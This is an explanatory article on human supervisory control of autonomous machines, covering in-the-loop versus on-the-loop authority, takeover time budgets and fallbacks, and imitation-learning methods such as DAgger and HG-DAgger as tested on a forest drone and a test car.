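# Human oversight of autonomous systems when the supervisor is not in direct control

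## What a supervisor does and how it differs from steering

In human oversight of an autonomous system, a person watches a machine that chooses its own actions and can influence what it does. The person may label the machine's past actions, respond to its requests for input, approve or block what it is about to do, stop it, or take over the controls. Engineers call this supervisory control. In direct control, by contrast, the person's commands move the machine from moment to moment, as in driving an ordinary car. "Supervisor" here means anyone who oversees the machine, whatever their job title.

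The idea of supervisory control developed around power stations, factories and cockpits, and Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did much to define it. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, traces the name to an analogy with managing people. A manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In supervisory control, a computer does the staff's work. It reads its sensors, acts, reads the effect and acts again, while the human sets the starting conditions and makes occasional adjustments. The report's simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button.

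Sheridan divided the work into five roles. The supervisor plans, which includes deciding what to hand to the computer and when to shut it down, and then teaches the computer the plan (the 1984 report has "instructs"). The supervisor also monitors the automatic operation, intervenes when a fault requires it, and learns from the experience to plan better. These roles run at different speeds. A monitoring supervisor sees the effect of a small adjustment almost at once, but what the supervisor learns may not reach the next plan for a long time. Sheridan's note *Automation* lists a sixth function, diagnosing, between monitoring and intervening. This matters for safety because a supervisor who has noticed that something is wrong still has to work out what it is.

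*Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control* (Moray, 1980) describes an operator who may do little but observe for long periods, then must become an active controller again when something abnormal happens. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called such a job "very boring but very responsible" and argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that it also erodes the abilities it depends on. Manual skill decays without practice, but operators usually take over because something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Attention also fades when nothing happens, a problem that became central to the inquiry into a test car's fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

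### When the person does nothing

If a driver in direct control stops acting, the car drifts out of its lane within seconds and everyone aboard knows it, but a supervised machine carries on as before even if its supervisor is asleep or out of the room. Safety then depends on whether the supervisor notices the danger, how much time remains to act, and the fallback, which is what the machine does by itself when it receives no human input.

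Quiet supervision is hard to judge from outside, because a supervisor who watches closely and rightly leaves the machine alone produces the same behaviour as one who isn't watching. According to Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, the difference is that the watchful supervisor would have intervened if an output had been bad. A month without incident is therefore weak evidence that the supervisor adds anything. A count of interventions is not much better, because operators can intervene too rarely or too often. According to Sheridan and Hennessy, they may act too rarely because the system has always done well, because they cannot cope and would rather avoid the responsibility, or because they forget. They may act too often because they distrust the system or like to be involved, and the extra corrections can make it unstable.

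### Machines that learn by copying

Many of the machines that people now supervise learn their behaviour from data, so explaining what a supervisor can do to them requires some terms from machine learning. Suppose a carmaker wants a car to reverse into its owner's garage. The car's state at any instant is its position, angle and speed relative to the door, along with any obstacles. A policy is the rule that turns what the car observes into an action, here a steering angle and a pedal pressure. The rule is usually a neural network, whose numerical settings come from training.

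In imitation learning, a person supplies the behaviour to copy. The owner parks by hand fifty times while the car records what its cameras saw and what the owner did, and a training program adjusts the network until its outputs match the owner's. This simplest version is called behavioural cloning. Each recorded steering angle is a label, a person's record of the right action for a state. The owner can also add labels later by reviewing video of the car's own attempts and noting how the wheel should have been turned.

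An owner who parks well never gets the car stuck at forty degrees to the door frame, so the recordings don't show how to get out of that position. If a small error by the network takes the car there, it is in an unseen state, meaning one unlike any in its training data, and nobody can confidently predict what the policy will do. A supervisor is most useful in such states. Labels can also make them less common. In DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), a training method that researchers used on a drone in a forest, an expert labels the states that the learner itself reaches.

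### Forms of authority

People use the phrase "human in the loop" for several of these jobs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) finds three traditions behind it. In aviation the human has to prevent harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons the human authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning the human's input serves as training data. One person may fill all three roles, but the roles give very different amounts of power over the machine. The table lists forms of authority from weakest to strongest.

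| Form of authority | In the garage | If the supervisor is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Label afterwards | The owner marks the errors in yesterday's video | Nothing changes; the attempt is already over |
| Answer a question | The car halts and sends a picture of a dark patch: shadow or step? | The car stays halted or relies on its own estimate, depending on the design |
| Approve or block an action | The owner accepts or rejects "reverse now" on a phone | The car stays put if it needs approval, and reverses if the owner has only a veto |
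| Stop the machine | The owner presses a stop button | The car keeps moving |
| Take over | The owner takes the wheel and pedals | The car keeps moving |

The order reflects how much of the machine's behaviour the person can determine at that moment, not how much harm the person prevents. A stop button needs almost no skill, so it may do more good than a steering wheel used by someone out of practice, provided that standing still is safe. Labelling an attempt comes too late to change its outcome, but it may improve every later attempt. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates real-time oversight, which changes a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, which retrains or redesigns the system. Slow review can still count as real-time oversight. Baum and Laux point out that if an organisation holds its decisions back until a reviewer has seen the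 batch, the reviewer can still prevent each one, even if the review takes days.

A supervisor who answers the machine's questions depends on the machine to send them. Deciding when to pass control or a decision to the human is called gating, and in this arrangement the machine does it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), lists the belief that a system will hand over control in unusual situations as a common false assumption. Such systems often cannot recognize the limits of their own competence, and even one that registers high uncertainty may have no mechanism for passing the decision to a person.

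A supervisor can also have formal authority without being able to prevent harm. According to Gaube and colleagues, an intervention can succeed only if the supervisor has permission, skill, willingness and a correct picture of the situation, and if an action is available that would address the risk. They warn that where these conditions are missing, an organisation has made someone responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it.

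### In the loop and on the loop

The last column of the table matters more than the "loop" metaphor suggests. Baum and Laux define a human in the loop as someone whose contribution the process needs to produce any output. A human on the loop stands outside a process that runs by default, and can prevent, change or override its output. *Humanwashing* (2026) reports much the same usage, in which "on the loop" usually means that a human could intervene but need not, though it objects that loop language of any kind does little to clarify who actually controls what.

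A small change of wording can move a person from one position to the other. On Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's 2000 scale of automation levels, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. On the scale, this is one more step towards automation. Baum and Laux regard it as a change of kind, and for safety they seem to be right, because a supervisor's absence delays the action at level 5 but is treated as consent at level 6.

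*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) distinguishes AI that controls something continuously in real time, such as a car or an aircraft, from AI that decides case by case, such as a system that handles insurance claims. A claim can wait overnight for review, but a moving car can't wait for someone to approve each steering adjustment. A designer can still require approval for particular manoeuvres. Baum and Laux imagine a car that needs confirmation before it changes lanes but picks its own route unless the human objects, so the same person is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing.

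Requiring human approval does not guarantee judgment, either. Someone who clicks "approve" on everything is in the loop by definition but oversees nothing. Baum and Laux think a well-prepared person on the loop may protect better than such an approver, which has consequences for how European law treats human involvement.

### The time budget

Anyone on the loop must be able to notice the danger, decide what to do and act within the time available.

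The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) formally defines the time available to staff who must work equipment by hand outside the main control room after a fire. The available time runs from the cue for an action to the harm that follows if nobody takes it. Operators must fit two things into that interval. The first is diagnosis time, in which they examine the data and decide, and the second is implementation time, which includes fetching equipment, travelling to the spot and checking that the action worked. With a moving machine, it is easier to end the interval earlier, at the last moment when an intervention can still prevent harm, because a car needs distance to stop. The time budget is the interval from the first sign of danger to that moment.

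A car travelling at 13 metres per second (about 47 km/h), with brakes that slow it by 7 metres per second every second, needs about 12 metres to stop (the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 169 / 14). If an obstacle is 40 metres ahead, braking must begin within the next 28 metres, which the car covers in about 2.1 seconds. If a supervisor needs, for illustration, 2.5 seconds to notice, decide and brake, the car travels 32.5 metres before it starts to slow. It then has 7.5 metres left and hits the obstacle at 8 metres per second. A driver who is already braking 40 metres from the obstacle stops with 28 metres to spare.

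The supervisor in this example is less than half a second too late, and modest changes to the situation matter more than any extra effort the supervisor could make. If the first sign comes at 50 metres, the supervisor has 2.9 seconds and succeeds. At 20 metres per second, with the obstacle again at 40 metres, the time available falls to less than 0.6 seconds. Moray observed that most processes under supervisory control are slow, perhaps because designers have always automated the fast ones, and named driving at speed in traffic as one of the exceptions.

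How long people need to take over is less settled than the arithmetic. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of drivers resuming control from an automated car. On average, drivers took over faster when the situation was more urgent, when they were not using a handheld device or doing a visual task, when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. The average takeover time and the spread rose together, so conditions that slow drivers down also make their takeover times less predictable. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang and colleagues, 2025) summarises that analysis and notes that drivers who are given more time take longer to take over, and do it better as a result. Its own review of 100 articles adds that giving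 drivers too much time can reduce their alertness.

An average reaction time is therefore a poor basis for design. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls an action feasible if people can complete it within the available time, and reliable only if different crews do so under varying conditions with a high success rate. An action that succeeds once in three attempts is feasible but not reliable. If a group of supervisors averages 2.0 seconds and the limit is 2.1, the average is within the limit, but many of them would still react too late and hit the obstacle.

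### The fallback

When the human cannot react quickly enough, the outcome depends on the fallback. Bainbridge argued that an industrial plant should shut down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap. If the process can run on safely for several minutes, a person has time to diagnose the problem and shut it down by hand. Failures that unfold within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She concluded that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. Nuclear stations already worked partly on this principle. Sheridan and Hennessy describe safety systems that respond to an extreme abnormality by electronically inserting boron rods and injecting coolant, and leave the follow-up to the operators.

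Shutting the system down is not always an option. An aircraft in flight has to be stabilised, and a car that stops in a fast lane creates a new danger, so its fallback may have to include driving to the roadside. People can have some influence over such responses in advance. Emergency braking happens too fast for a supervisor to correct, as Baum and Laux note, though someone may be able to set its sensitivity.

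A harder problem is that a fallback needs a trigger. The EDPS recommends guardrails that halt a system or change its actions when conditions exceed what it can handle, but these work only if the system detects those conditions. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. An automatic brake that relies on the same detection will also miss the truck. The supervisor then has the whole time budget but no alarm to prompt a response, and has to notice the truck unaided.

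## A forest drone whose pilot's corrections are recorded but not carried out

In the garage example, the owner's weakest power was to mark the errors in yesterday's video. *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues, 2012) describes how researchers at Carnegie Mellon University taught a small drone to fly through a forest in much the same way. The drone was a commercial quadrotor, a helicopter with four rotors, that weighed 420 grams and had one forward-facing camera. It flew ahead at a fixed speed and height. The policy controlled only its speed to the left or right, and the task was to avoid the trees.

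For the first flights a pilot steered by joystick. After that the policy steered, and the pilot kept moving a joystick that no longer steered anything. A computer recorded each movement as a label, while the drone followed its own policy's command. A pilot who put the stick down would not have changed the flight. The corrections affected the drone only after the researchers had retrained its policy on them. (The pilot could still take over in an emergency, a detail that later became important.)

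### Why copying good flights fails

Behavioural cloning from hand-flown flights is the obvious way to train such a drone, but it has the same weakness as in the garage. A competent pilot notices a tree early and drifts past it, so most of the recordings show straight flight with trees off to the side. The policy copies this imperfectly, and eventually the drone is heading for a trunk, closer to it than the pilot ever was. It can then avoid the trunk only by turning hard, which the recordings never show.

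More recordings of the same kind do not fix this. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), which introduced DAgger, had already described the problem in two video games. In a racing game whose track floats in space, a policy trained to copy a human player's laps kept falling off. Training on more laps did not help, because the laps were all very similar. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The policy trained to copy it often left Mario stuck right against an obstacle, a position that never occurred in the planner's demonstrations.

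Standard machine learning assumes that a prediction does not affect the next input. This holds for a spam filter, since misjudging one message does not change the next. But when a drone turns the wrong way, its next camera image changes, and it may end up in a situation absent from its training data.

### DAgger step by step

DAgger takes the states from the learner's own flights and the labels from the expert. On the drone it worked as follows.

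1. The pilot flies by hand, and the computer stores each camera image with the pilot's command.
2. A training program fits a first policy to these pairs.
3. The drone flies under that policy. For each image, the pilot gives the command that would have been right, and the computer stores it without sending it to the drone.
4. The program adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones and fits a new policy to the whole collection.
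5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat for a set number of rounds. The researchers then keep the policy that best matches the expert in the states it reaches itself.

If the first policy steers the drone toward a trunk, the pilot pushes the stick hard to one side, and the program records a turn that the earlier data lacked. The program retrains on all the data, so it also keeps the ordinary straight stretches. In the racing game, where each round added one lap of data, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never after fifteen.

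The original algorithm also has an option to let the expert's actions control the machine for a fraction of the time, with that fraction shrinking each round. The drone team did not use this option, so in step 3 only the policy controlled the drone.

That policy was simple by current standards. Software turned each image into a long list of numbers describing edges, texture and apparent motion in overlapping windows, then added a few more for recent commands, sideways drift and heading. The policy multiplied each number by a weight and summed the results to get a left-right speed. Training found the weights whose output came closest to the pilot's commands.

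### How small errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, bound how much worse a copied policy can perform than the expert it copies. If a task lasts T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and the policy picks the wrong action with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, its expected total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as εT².

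If ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 0.001 × 100² = 10, out of a greatest possible cost of 100. The square comes from mistakes that affect every later step. If the first mistake puts the drone in a state it never gets out of, and every remaining step costs 1, then a mistake at step 1 costs 100, one at step 2 costs 99, and so on down to 1. Each has a probability of about 0.001, so the expected cost is roughly 0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1), or about 5. This is half the bound, and it also grows with the square of T. In the DAgger paper, Ross and colleagues point out that the bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the cost of copying does grow this way.

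They also proved a better bound for a policy whose error rate is ε in the states it reaches itself. Its extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. In the example, with u = 1, this bound is 1 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, a hundredth of the bound for copying. Doubling the length of the task raises the bound for copying to 40 and this one to 0.2. DAgger finds a policy of this kind, apart from a constant that does not grow with T, if several assumptions hold.

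The first is that mistakes are recoverable, as when a drone has room to turn after a bad command. If the expert needs ten steps at full cost to get back on course, u is about 10 and the bound rises to 1. If one mistake ruins the whole run, as when the drone hits a tree, u can be as large as 100, and DAgger's bound is no better than the bound for copying.

The two error rates are also measured on different states. For copying, ε is the error rate on the expert's states, which are mostly easy. For DAgger, it is the error rate on the states that the successive policies reached during training, some of which require awkward recoveries that are harder to learn. The comparison of 10 with 0.1 assumes that the two rates are equal, though in this example DAgger's rate could be 100 times the copying rate before its advantage disappeared.

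The proof also requires a training method whose average error over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uT. The drone had three, so the case for its safety has to rest on how it flew, not on the theorem. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) express the same reservation about DAgger in general in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning. They write that the bounds depend on their assumptions and do not guarantee performance with finite data, and that corrections help only if they are accurate and cover the failures that matter.

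### Whether copying is really so much worse

For years this comparison was a standard argument for having an expert label the learner's own states. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) challenged it in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. They accept that the older bound is correct for a given ε, but they count errors by whole runs, so a run is wrong if the learner chooses a different action from the expert at any step. Until the first difference, the two are in the same states, so the share of wrong runs is the same whether the learner or the expert is in control. The extra cost is at most that share times the greatest possible cost of a run.

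In the example, an error rate of 0.001 per step could spoil up to one run in ten, which gives the bound of 10 (0.1 × 100). If only one run in a thousand contains an error, the bound is 0.1. Foster and colleagues prove that training with the logarithmic loss, a common objective, makes the share of wrong runs fall in proportion to the number of demonstrations. For a network that uses the same weights at every step, as almost all do, this share does not rise with the length of the task. The bound for plain copying then grows in proportion to T, as DAgger's does, and without further assumptions no interactive method can improve on it in general.

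The result assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same state and that the network can represent the expert's policy exactly. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between the network's performance and the expert's did not widen as the task got longer. Foster and colleagues still expect interactive methods to help in practice, because of factors their theory leaves out, such as a network that cannot fully represent the expert's policy.

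The forest drone very probably fell under that exception, since a weighted sum of image features is unlikely to reproduce a pilot's judgement exactly. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) reported results consistent with this in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, where they ran both methods on 100 randomly generated grid worlds with a flawless simulated supervisor. Labelling the learner's states gave clearly better results than copying when the policy was a simple linear one, but the two methods did equally well with deep decision trees, which could represent the supervisor's policy.

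Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) raise a second challenge in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, arguing that the reassuring result does not carry over to most robots. In a game, the learner either presses the right button or doesn't. But if a pilot commands 0.47 of a full left turn, a copy will produce 0.46 or 0.48 and almost never match exactly, so every run is wrong if only exact matches count as correct. They prove that for some systems the error of a smooth, deterministic copy grows exponentially with the length of the task, even if the system is stable, meaning that small disturbances die away by themselves.

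The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps their own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which system it is in. A learner that imitates the demonstrations well must therefore destabilise one of the two systems. If the system may be unstable, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid the exponential growth.

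For stable systems, copying works if the demonstrations are varied enough, and the proof does not cover some more complex policies, including those that commit to several actions at a time (action chunking). *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), a follow-up on continuous control, develops both ideas. According to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), the error of a policy that sees only the current state can double with every step. Chunking slows this growth, but so does acting on older observations, which suggests the benefit does not come from making fewer decisions.

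The two sides contradict each other less than their papers' titles suggest. Foster and colleagues show what copying can achieve under favourable conditions, while Simchowitz and colleagues constructed systems in which it fails. The simulated walking robot also had continuous actions, yet copying did not get worse over longer runs. The original contrast between εT² and εT no longer holds in general, but a narrower version still applies to the forest drone. If the demonstrations are all alike and the policy is a crude copy of the expert, the data must come from something other than good flights.

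A recent experiment isolated the effect of the choice of training states. Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026), in *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, trained a robot arm to push objects aside until it could grasp a target, although the arm often blocked its own camera. They compared two policies, each trained on 26,373 labels from the same teacher. The policy trained on the teacher's own states succeeded in 66.7% of simulated test scenes, and the one whose data included the learner's states succeeded in 87.8%. This is strong evidence for DAgger's central idea, but the teacher was a program that knew every object's position and never misjudged a push for lack of feedback.

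### Labelling without feedback

Ross and colleagues found that correcting the drone was harder for the human pilot than flying it. Someone who steers normally turns a little, sees what happens and adjusts. In a DAgger round, the drone did not respond to the stick, so the pilot could easily tell whether to go left or right but had trouble judging how far. The pilot tended to turn too much, and a policy trained on these exaggerated turns soon flew worse.

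The team added a vertical line to the pilot's view of the camera image. The line moved left or right with the joystick and showed roughly where the drone would go if it carried out the command. This restored some of the missing feedback, and the pilot's labels improved.

The pilot's corrections also came late. People who steer know what they are about to do, but the pilot had to react to a policy that might suddenly turn towards a tree. The drone sent 10 to 15 images per second, so a half-second delay would mislabel five to seven of them, just when the correct turn mattered most. The researchers therefore let the pilot label the images after the flight, from a replay at a third of the speed. The same delay then covers only about two images, though a faster drone would need a slower replay.

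The slower replay gives the pilot more time for each label, but the correction arrives only after the flight. Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018) object in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* that this delay rules out tasks in which human and machine must interact in real time. They also doubt that the labels capture what the pilot meant, for instance whether a movement stood for a slight correction or a sharp turn.

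Laskey and colleagues tested that doubt with people. Ten students at the University of California, Berkeley, taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Each gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, then trained one policy with 40 more demonstrations and another by labelling 40 of the robot's attempts. To label an attempt, they watched it on video at half speed and used a mouse to show how the arm should have moved, while an overlay displayed the size of each correction. The policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained partly on labels about 40%.

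To find out why, the researchers had five of the students steer the robot by hand and then try to reproduce their own commands by labelling video of their runs through the interface. The correlation between the labels and the real commands was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for moving the arm in and out, where 1 would mean that the two rose and fell together perfectly. The students could not accurately reproduce their own steering from video, even with help much like the forest pilot's.

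This was a small pilot study whose participants had practised labelling on only five runs, and a skilled drone pilot might do better. Bad labels may not fully explain the result, because the robot's own attempts also took it into positions that called for backing up or changing direction quickly, and the policies trained on those attempts made larger errors on held-out data. Still, the result is the opposite of the one from the robot arm with a software teacher, and the quality of the labels is the most plausible reason. People find it hardest to give good labels in the situations where the learner makes mistakes, which is also where the labels are needed.

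Laskey and colleagues also use a racing example to warn that retraining on a supervisor's corrections can fail. A car reaches a fork between a paved road and a muddy track, and its poor first policy takes the track. The supervisor marks that one decision as wrong, then labels hundreds of states along the mud, where the car drives about as well as anyone could. The policy agrees with the supervisor in nearly all of these states, so retraining may never send it down the paved road. They prove that in some environments this can happen even with unlimited data, while plain copying of the supervisor finds the best policy. The example depends on a policy too simple to treat the two roads differently, and a more flexible one can avoid the problem.

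Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) explain in *HG-DAgger* that sharing control between expert and policy does not solve the problem of feedback. If the expert's commands take effect only some of the time, the controls seem to lag, so people overcorrect and the machine may become unstable. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) reports the same difficulty with constant switching and proposes leaving the expert in control while adding noise to the demonstrations. The expert then demonstrates recoveries by correcting the disturbances, and can feel how the machine responds.

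### What happened in the forest

The team began indoors, flying the drone among plastic trees at 0.35 metres per second. The drone trained on 11 arrangements of obstacles. The pilot had to intervene in fewer of them after each round, and in none after three rounds. The team then moved outdoors and trained separate policies for a park and for a thick forest.

| | Park | Dense forest |
|---|---|---|
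| Trees | About one per 12 × 12 m | About one per 3 × 3 m |
| Speed | About 1 m/s | About 1.5 m/s |
| Training flights | 1 km over three rounds | 1.2 km over three rounds |
| Further test flights | 800 m | 400 m |
| Average distance per failure | About 50 m | About 40 m |
| The same, without failures from the narrow view or from branches and leaves | About 120 m | About 120 m |
| Human pilot | More than 220 m without hitting a tree | About 80 m per failure |

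In total, the drone flew 3.4 kilometres and avoided more than 680 trees. That count includes every tree that passed through the camera's view and out at the side, so it overstates how much avoiding the drone did. The drone made a substantial turn for 41% of the trees it passed in the park and 62% in the forest, compared with 54% and 66% for the pilot. Distance per failure is a better measure of safety, and at these speeds it works out to a failure about every 50 seconds in the park and every 27 seconds in the forest.

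The forest result is surprisingly close to the park result, given the extra trees and the higher speed. However, the researchers used a newer drone with a sharper camera in the forest, so the two results are not directly comparable. Using the park policy, the drone also flew 100 metres without crashing in a new, slightly denser area. Its radio link did not allow it to fly farther.

DAgger seemed to correct the kind of error it was meant for. After the first round, the drone sometimes flew into large trees in plain view, but by the third it rarely did. The forest policy got slightly worse in the second round before it improved. The team compared each round with the one before, not with a policy trained on the same amount of additional hand-flown data, so some of the gain may come from having more data.

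Further labels would have done little to prevent most of the remaining failures. In the park, 29.3% came from the camera's narrow field of view. The drone would turn away from one tree, see a second, and swerve back into the side of the first, which was now out of view. The policy had almost no memory of earlier images, so a correct label for the current image could not help it account for the first tree. Another 31.7% involved branches, leaves and other obstacles that were hard to make out. Few of these appeared in the training data, and the pilot, who saw the same blurred images as the drone, often could not distinguish them from the background well enough to label the images correctly.

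### Whether the pilot was ever in control

Goecks and colleagues write that the DAgger observer is "never in direct control of the policy", so "safety is not guaranteed". The drone may reach states it has not seen before and fail catastrophically. They cite the forest drone paper for this point.

The objection is correct about DAgger in its pure form. The pilot's corrections are only recorded as labels, so they cannot prevent a crash. The method even depends on letting a half-trained policy make mistakes, because those mistakes show where labels are missing. Kelly and colleagues also consider this dangerous during training.

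That description leaves out two safeguards used in the forest flights. Ross and colleagues let the pilot take over or force an emergency landing when a crash seemed likely, and they kept the drone on a light tether outdoors. The pilot's work as a labeller had no influence on the flight in progress, but the pilot also served as a guard, with the strongest form of authority in the previous section's table and a way to stop the flight.

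The conclusion that safety was not guaranteed still holds, because a takeover only works if there is time for it. In the dense forest, the drone passed a tree about every 5 metres, or every 3.3 seconds. If a trunk came into view 1.5 metres ahead, the pilot would have had one second to notice it, decide and get the drone to respond. The drone also took time to respond, and in one recorded sequence it was still rolling to the left after it had cleared the tree. A tether works without anyone reacting, but it only limits where a drone can go, so the drone can still hit a tree within reach. The experiment was acceptable mostly because a 420-gram drone at walking pace does little damage, and the same arrangement would be reckless on a car.

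The takeovers also left gaps in the data. DAgger needs labels for all the states that the policy reaches, including the last moments before a collision. When the pilot stepped in, the drone never reached those states, so nobody labelled them. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that they trained only on the part of the policy's experience that fell within a "safe" region. They say DAgger's guarantees still hold as long as it is possible to learn a policy that stays inside that region.

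Some of the lost labels would have been useless, because when a drone is so close to a trunk that no command can save it, there is no right action to record. The more important labels are from slightly earlier states, where a hard turn would still have worked but a careful pilot had already taken over. A more cautious pilot loses more of these labels, so the safeguard that protects the drone in training removes some of the examples it would most need later. When the finished policy flies without a pilot and drifts out of the safe region, it has not been trained on labels for that situation, and no one is there to take over. One response is to record what the human does during a takeover and train on that as well, as Goecks and colleagues and Kelly and colleagues both did.

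## A test car and a landing drone whose supervisor can take over

The pilot's takeovers in the forest protected the drone but left gaps in the training data. Two experiments from 2018 instead used takeovers as training data. A person watches a half-trained policy, takes the controls when it seems to be going wrong, and gives them back once the danger has passed. The next version of the policy learns from a recording of what the person did while in control. Kelly and colleagues tried this with a car that had to weave between obstacles, and Goecks and colleagues with a simulated drone that had to land on a small platform.

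Both teams also present the arrangement as a safer way to train than DAgger, because the supervisor's commands take effect immediately. The added safety depends on whether the supervisor notices trouble in time.

### Human gating

Kelly and colleagues named their method HG-DAgger, for human-gated DAgger. Human gating means that a person decides when control passes. At each time step, the car follows this rule:

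command = g(x) · π_H(x) + (1 − g(x)) · π_N(o)

Here x is the state, π_H(x) is the human expert's command, and π_N(o) is the command of the policy in training, the "novice". The switch g(x) is 1 if the expert judges the state unsafe and 0 otherwise. If the expert would steer 5 degrees left and the policy 2 degrees right, the car steers 5 degrees left when g = 1 and 2 degrees right when g = 0, never an angle in between. The policy works from an observation, o, instead of the full state because the expert can see more than the policy's inputs contain.

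Training starts with behavioural cloning. The resulting policy drives until the expert thinks it has entered an unsafe state. The expert then takes over, steers back to a safe position without interruption, and returns control. Only the commands from these recoveries enter the data. After each round, the policy trains again on all the data so far, as in DAgger.

For comparison, Kelly and colleagues used a version of DAgger in which the car obeyed either the expert or the policy, selected at random at every time step. The forest team had left out this random switching. The expert's probability of control was 85% in the first round and fell to about 44% by the fifth. At 44%, the expert's commands take effect for five steps in a row less than 2% of the time, which makes the controls seem to lag.

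Kelly and colleagues' concern about this "perceived actuator lag" comes from earlier research on pilots and remote control. They did not measure the lag or its effect on their own driver.

HG-DAgger gives the supervisor uninterrupted control after a takeover, but it records no labels while the policy drives. DAgger's theoretical bound assumes labels throughout the learner's runs, so it does not apply to HG-DAgger.

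### A kilometre of driving per method

The car had to weave between stationary cars on a one-way road with two lanes, each 3 metres wide. The stationary cars were about 30 metres apart, each in a randomly chosen lane. The policy received seven numbers instead of camera images: the car's sideways position, heading and speed, its distance to each edge of the lane, and its distance to the nearest stationary car in each lane. It returned a steering angle and a speed.

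The researchers compared HG-DAgger with DAgger and plain behavioural cloning. Each method started from the same policy, trained on 10,000 of the expert's labels, and then added five rounds of 2,000 labels. The last HG-DAgger round fell short of 2,000 because the policy too rarely needed the expert to take over. Equal numbers of labels do not mean equal work for the expert, because HG-DAgger counts only the labels from takeovers. As the policy improves, the expert has to watch for longer to collect each 2,000.

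In simulation, HG-DAgger's collision and road-departure rates fell faster and more steadily than those of the other two methods. DAgger became erratic in the later rounds. Kelly and colleagues suspect that as the expert's share of control shrank, the lag began to degrade the expert's labels. The timing is consistent with this, but the expert's shrinking share also gave the policy more influence over which states entered the data, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

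The team then repeated the training on a real car, an MG from the Chinese manufacturer SAIC. The obstacle cars were simulated, and the expert could see them on a display. The expert had a second steering wheel and set of pedals. Turning the wheel took control from the policy, and pressing a button gave it back. A separate safety driver monitored the car throughout training and testing.

The finished policies drove the same five obstacle courses, with these results:

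| Method | Collisions | Road departures |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

Kelly and colleagues say that this is too little data for firm statistical conclusions, and that the results mainly suggest the method deserves more testing on real cars. Their reported rates imply only about a kilometre of driving per method. If the HG-DAgger policy hit something once per kilometre on average, as the other two did, it would still have more than a one-in-three chance of completing a kilometre without a collision. Its advantage over behavioural cloning in staying on the road is harder to attribute to luck. A policy that left the road six times per kilometre on average would complete a kilometre without leaving it about once in 400 attempts, if the departures were independent. They may not have been independent on a handful of fixed courses, since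 one awkward arrangement of obstacles could cause several.

The HG-DAgger policy also steered more like the human driver. By a standard measure of distance between distributions, its steering angles were 21% closer to the human's than the DAgger policy's were.

### A doubt score that learns from takeovers

Kelly and colleagues also used the takeovers to set an alarm threshold. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, had built a policy from an ensemble, a set of neural networks that all learn the same task. The networks give similar outputs in states like those in the training data, because they were all fitted to the same examples, but their outputs diverge in unfamiliar states, where no examples constrain them. The amount of disagreement, which Menda and colleagues call "doubt", therefore indicates how unfamiliar a state is.

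HG-DAgger calculates doubt from the variance of the networks' steering commands and the variance of their speed commands. It squares the two variances, adds the squares and takes the square root of the sum. If the variances are 3 and 4, the doubt is √(9 + 16) = 5.

An unfamiliar state is not always dangerous, but Menda and colleagues assume that experts usually keep some distance from walls and other hazards. If so, states missing from an expert's demonstrations are more likely to be close to a hazard. Their own method automatically limits when the policy may act, allowing it only if its uncertainty is below one limit and its action is close enough to the expert's. The user chooses the limits.

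Kelly and colleagues set the limit using the expert's takeovers. The computer logged the policy's doubt at each one, and the limit is the average of the last quarter of the logged values. Those values come from the later rounds, when the policy most resembled the finished one.

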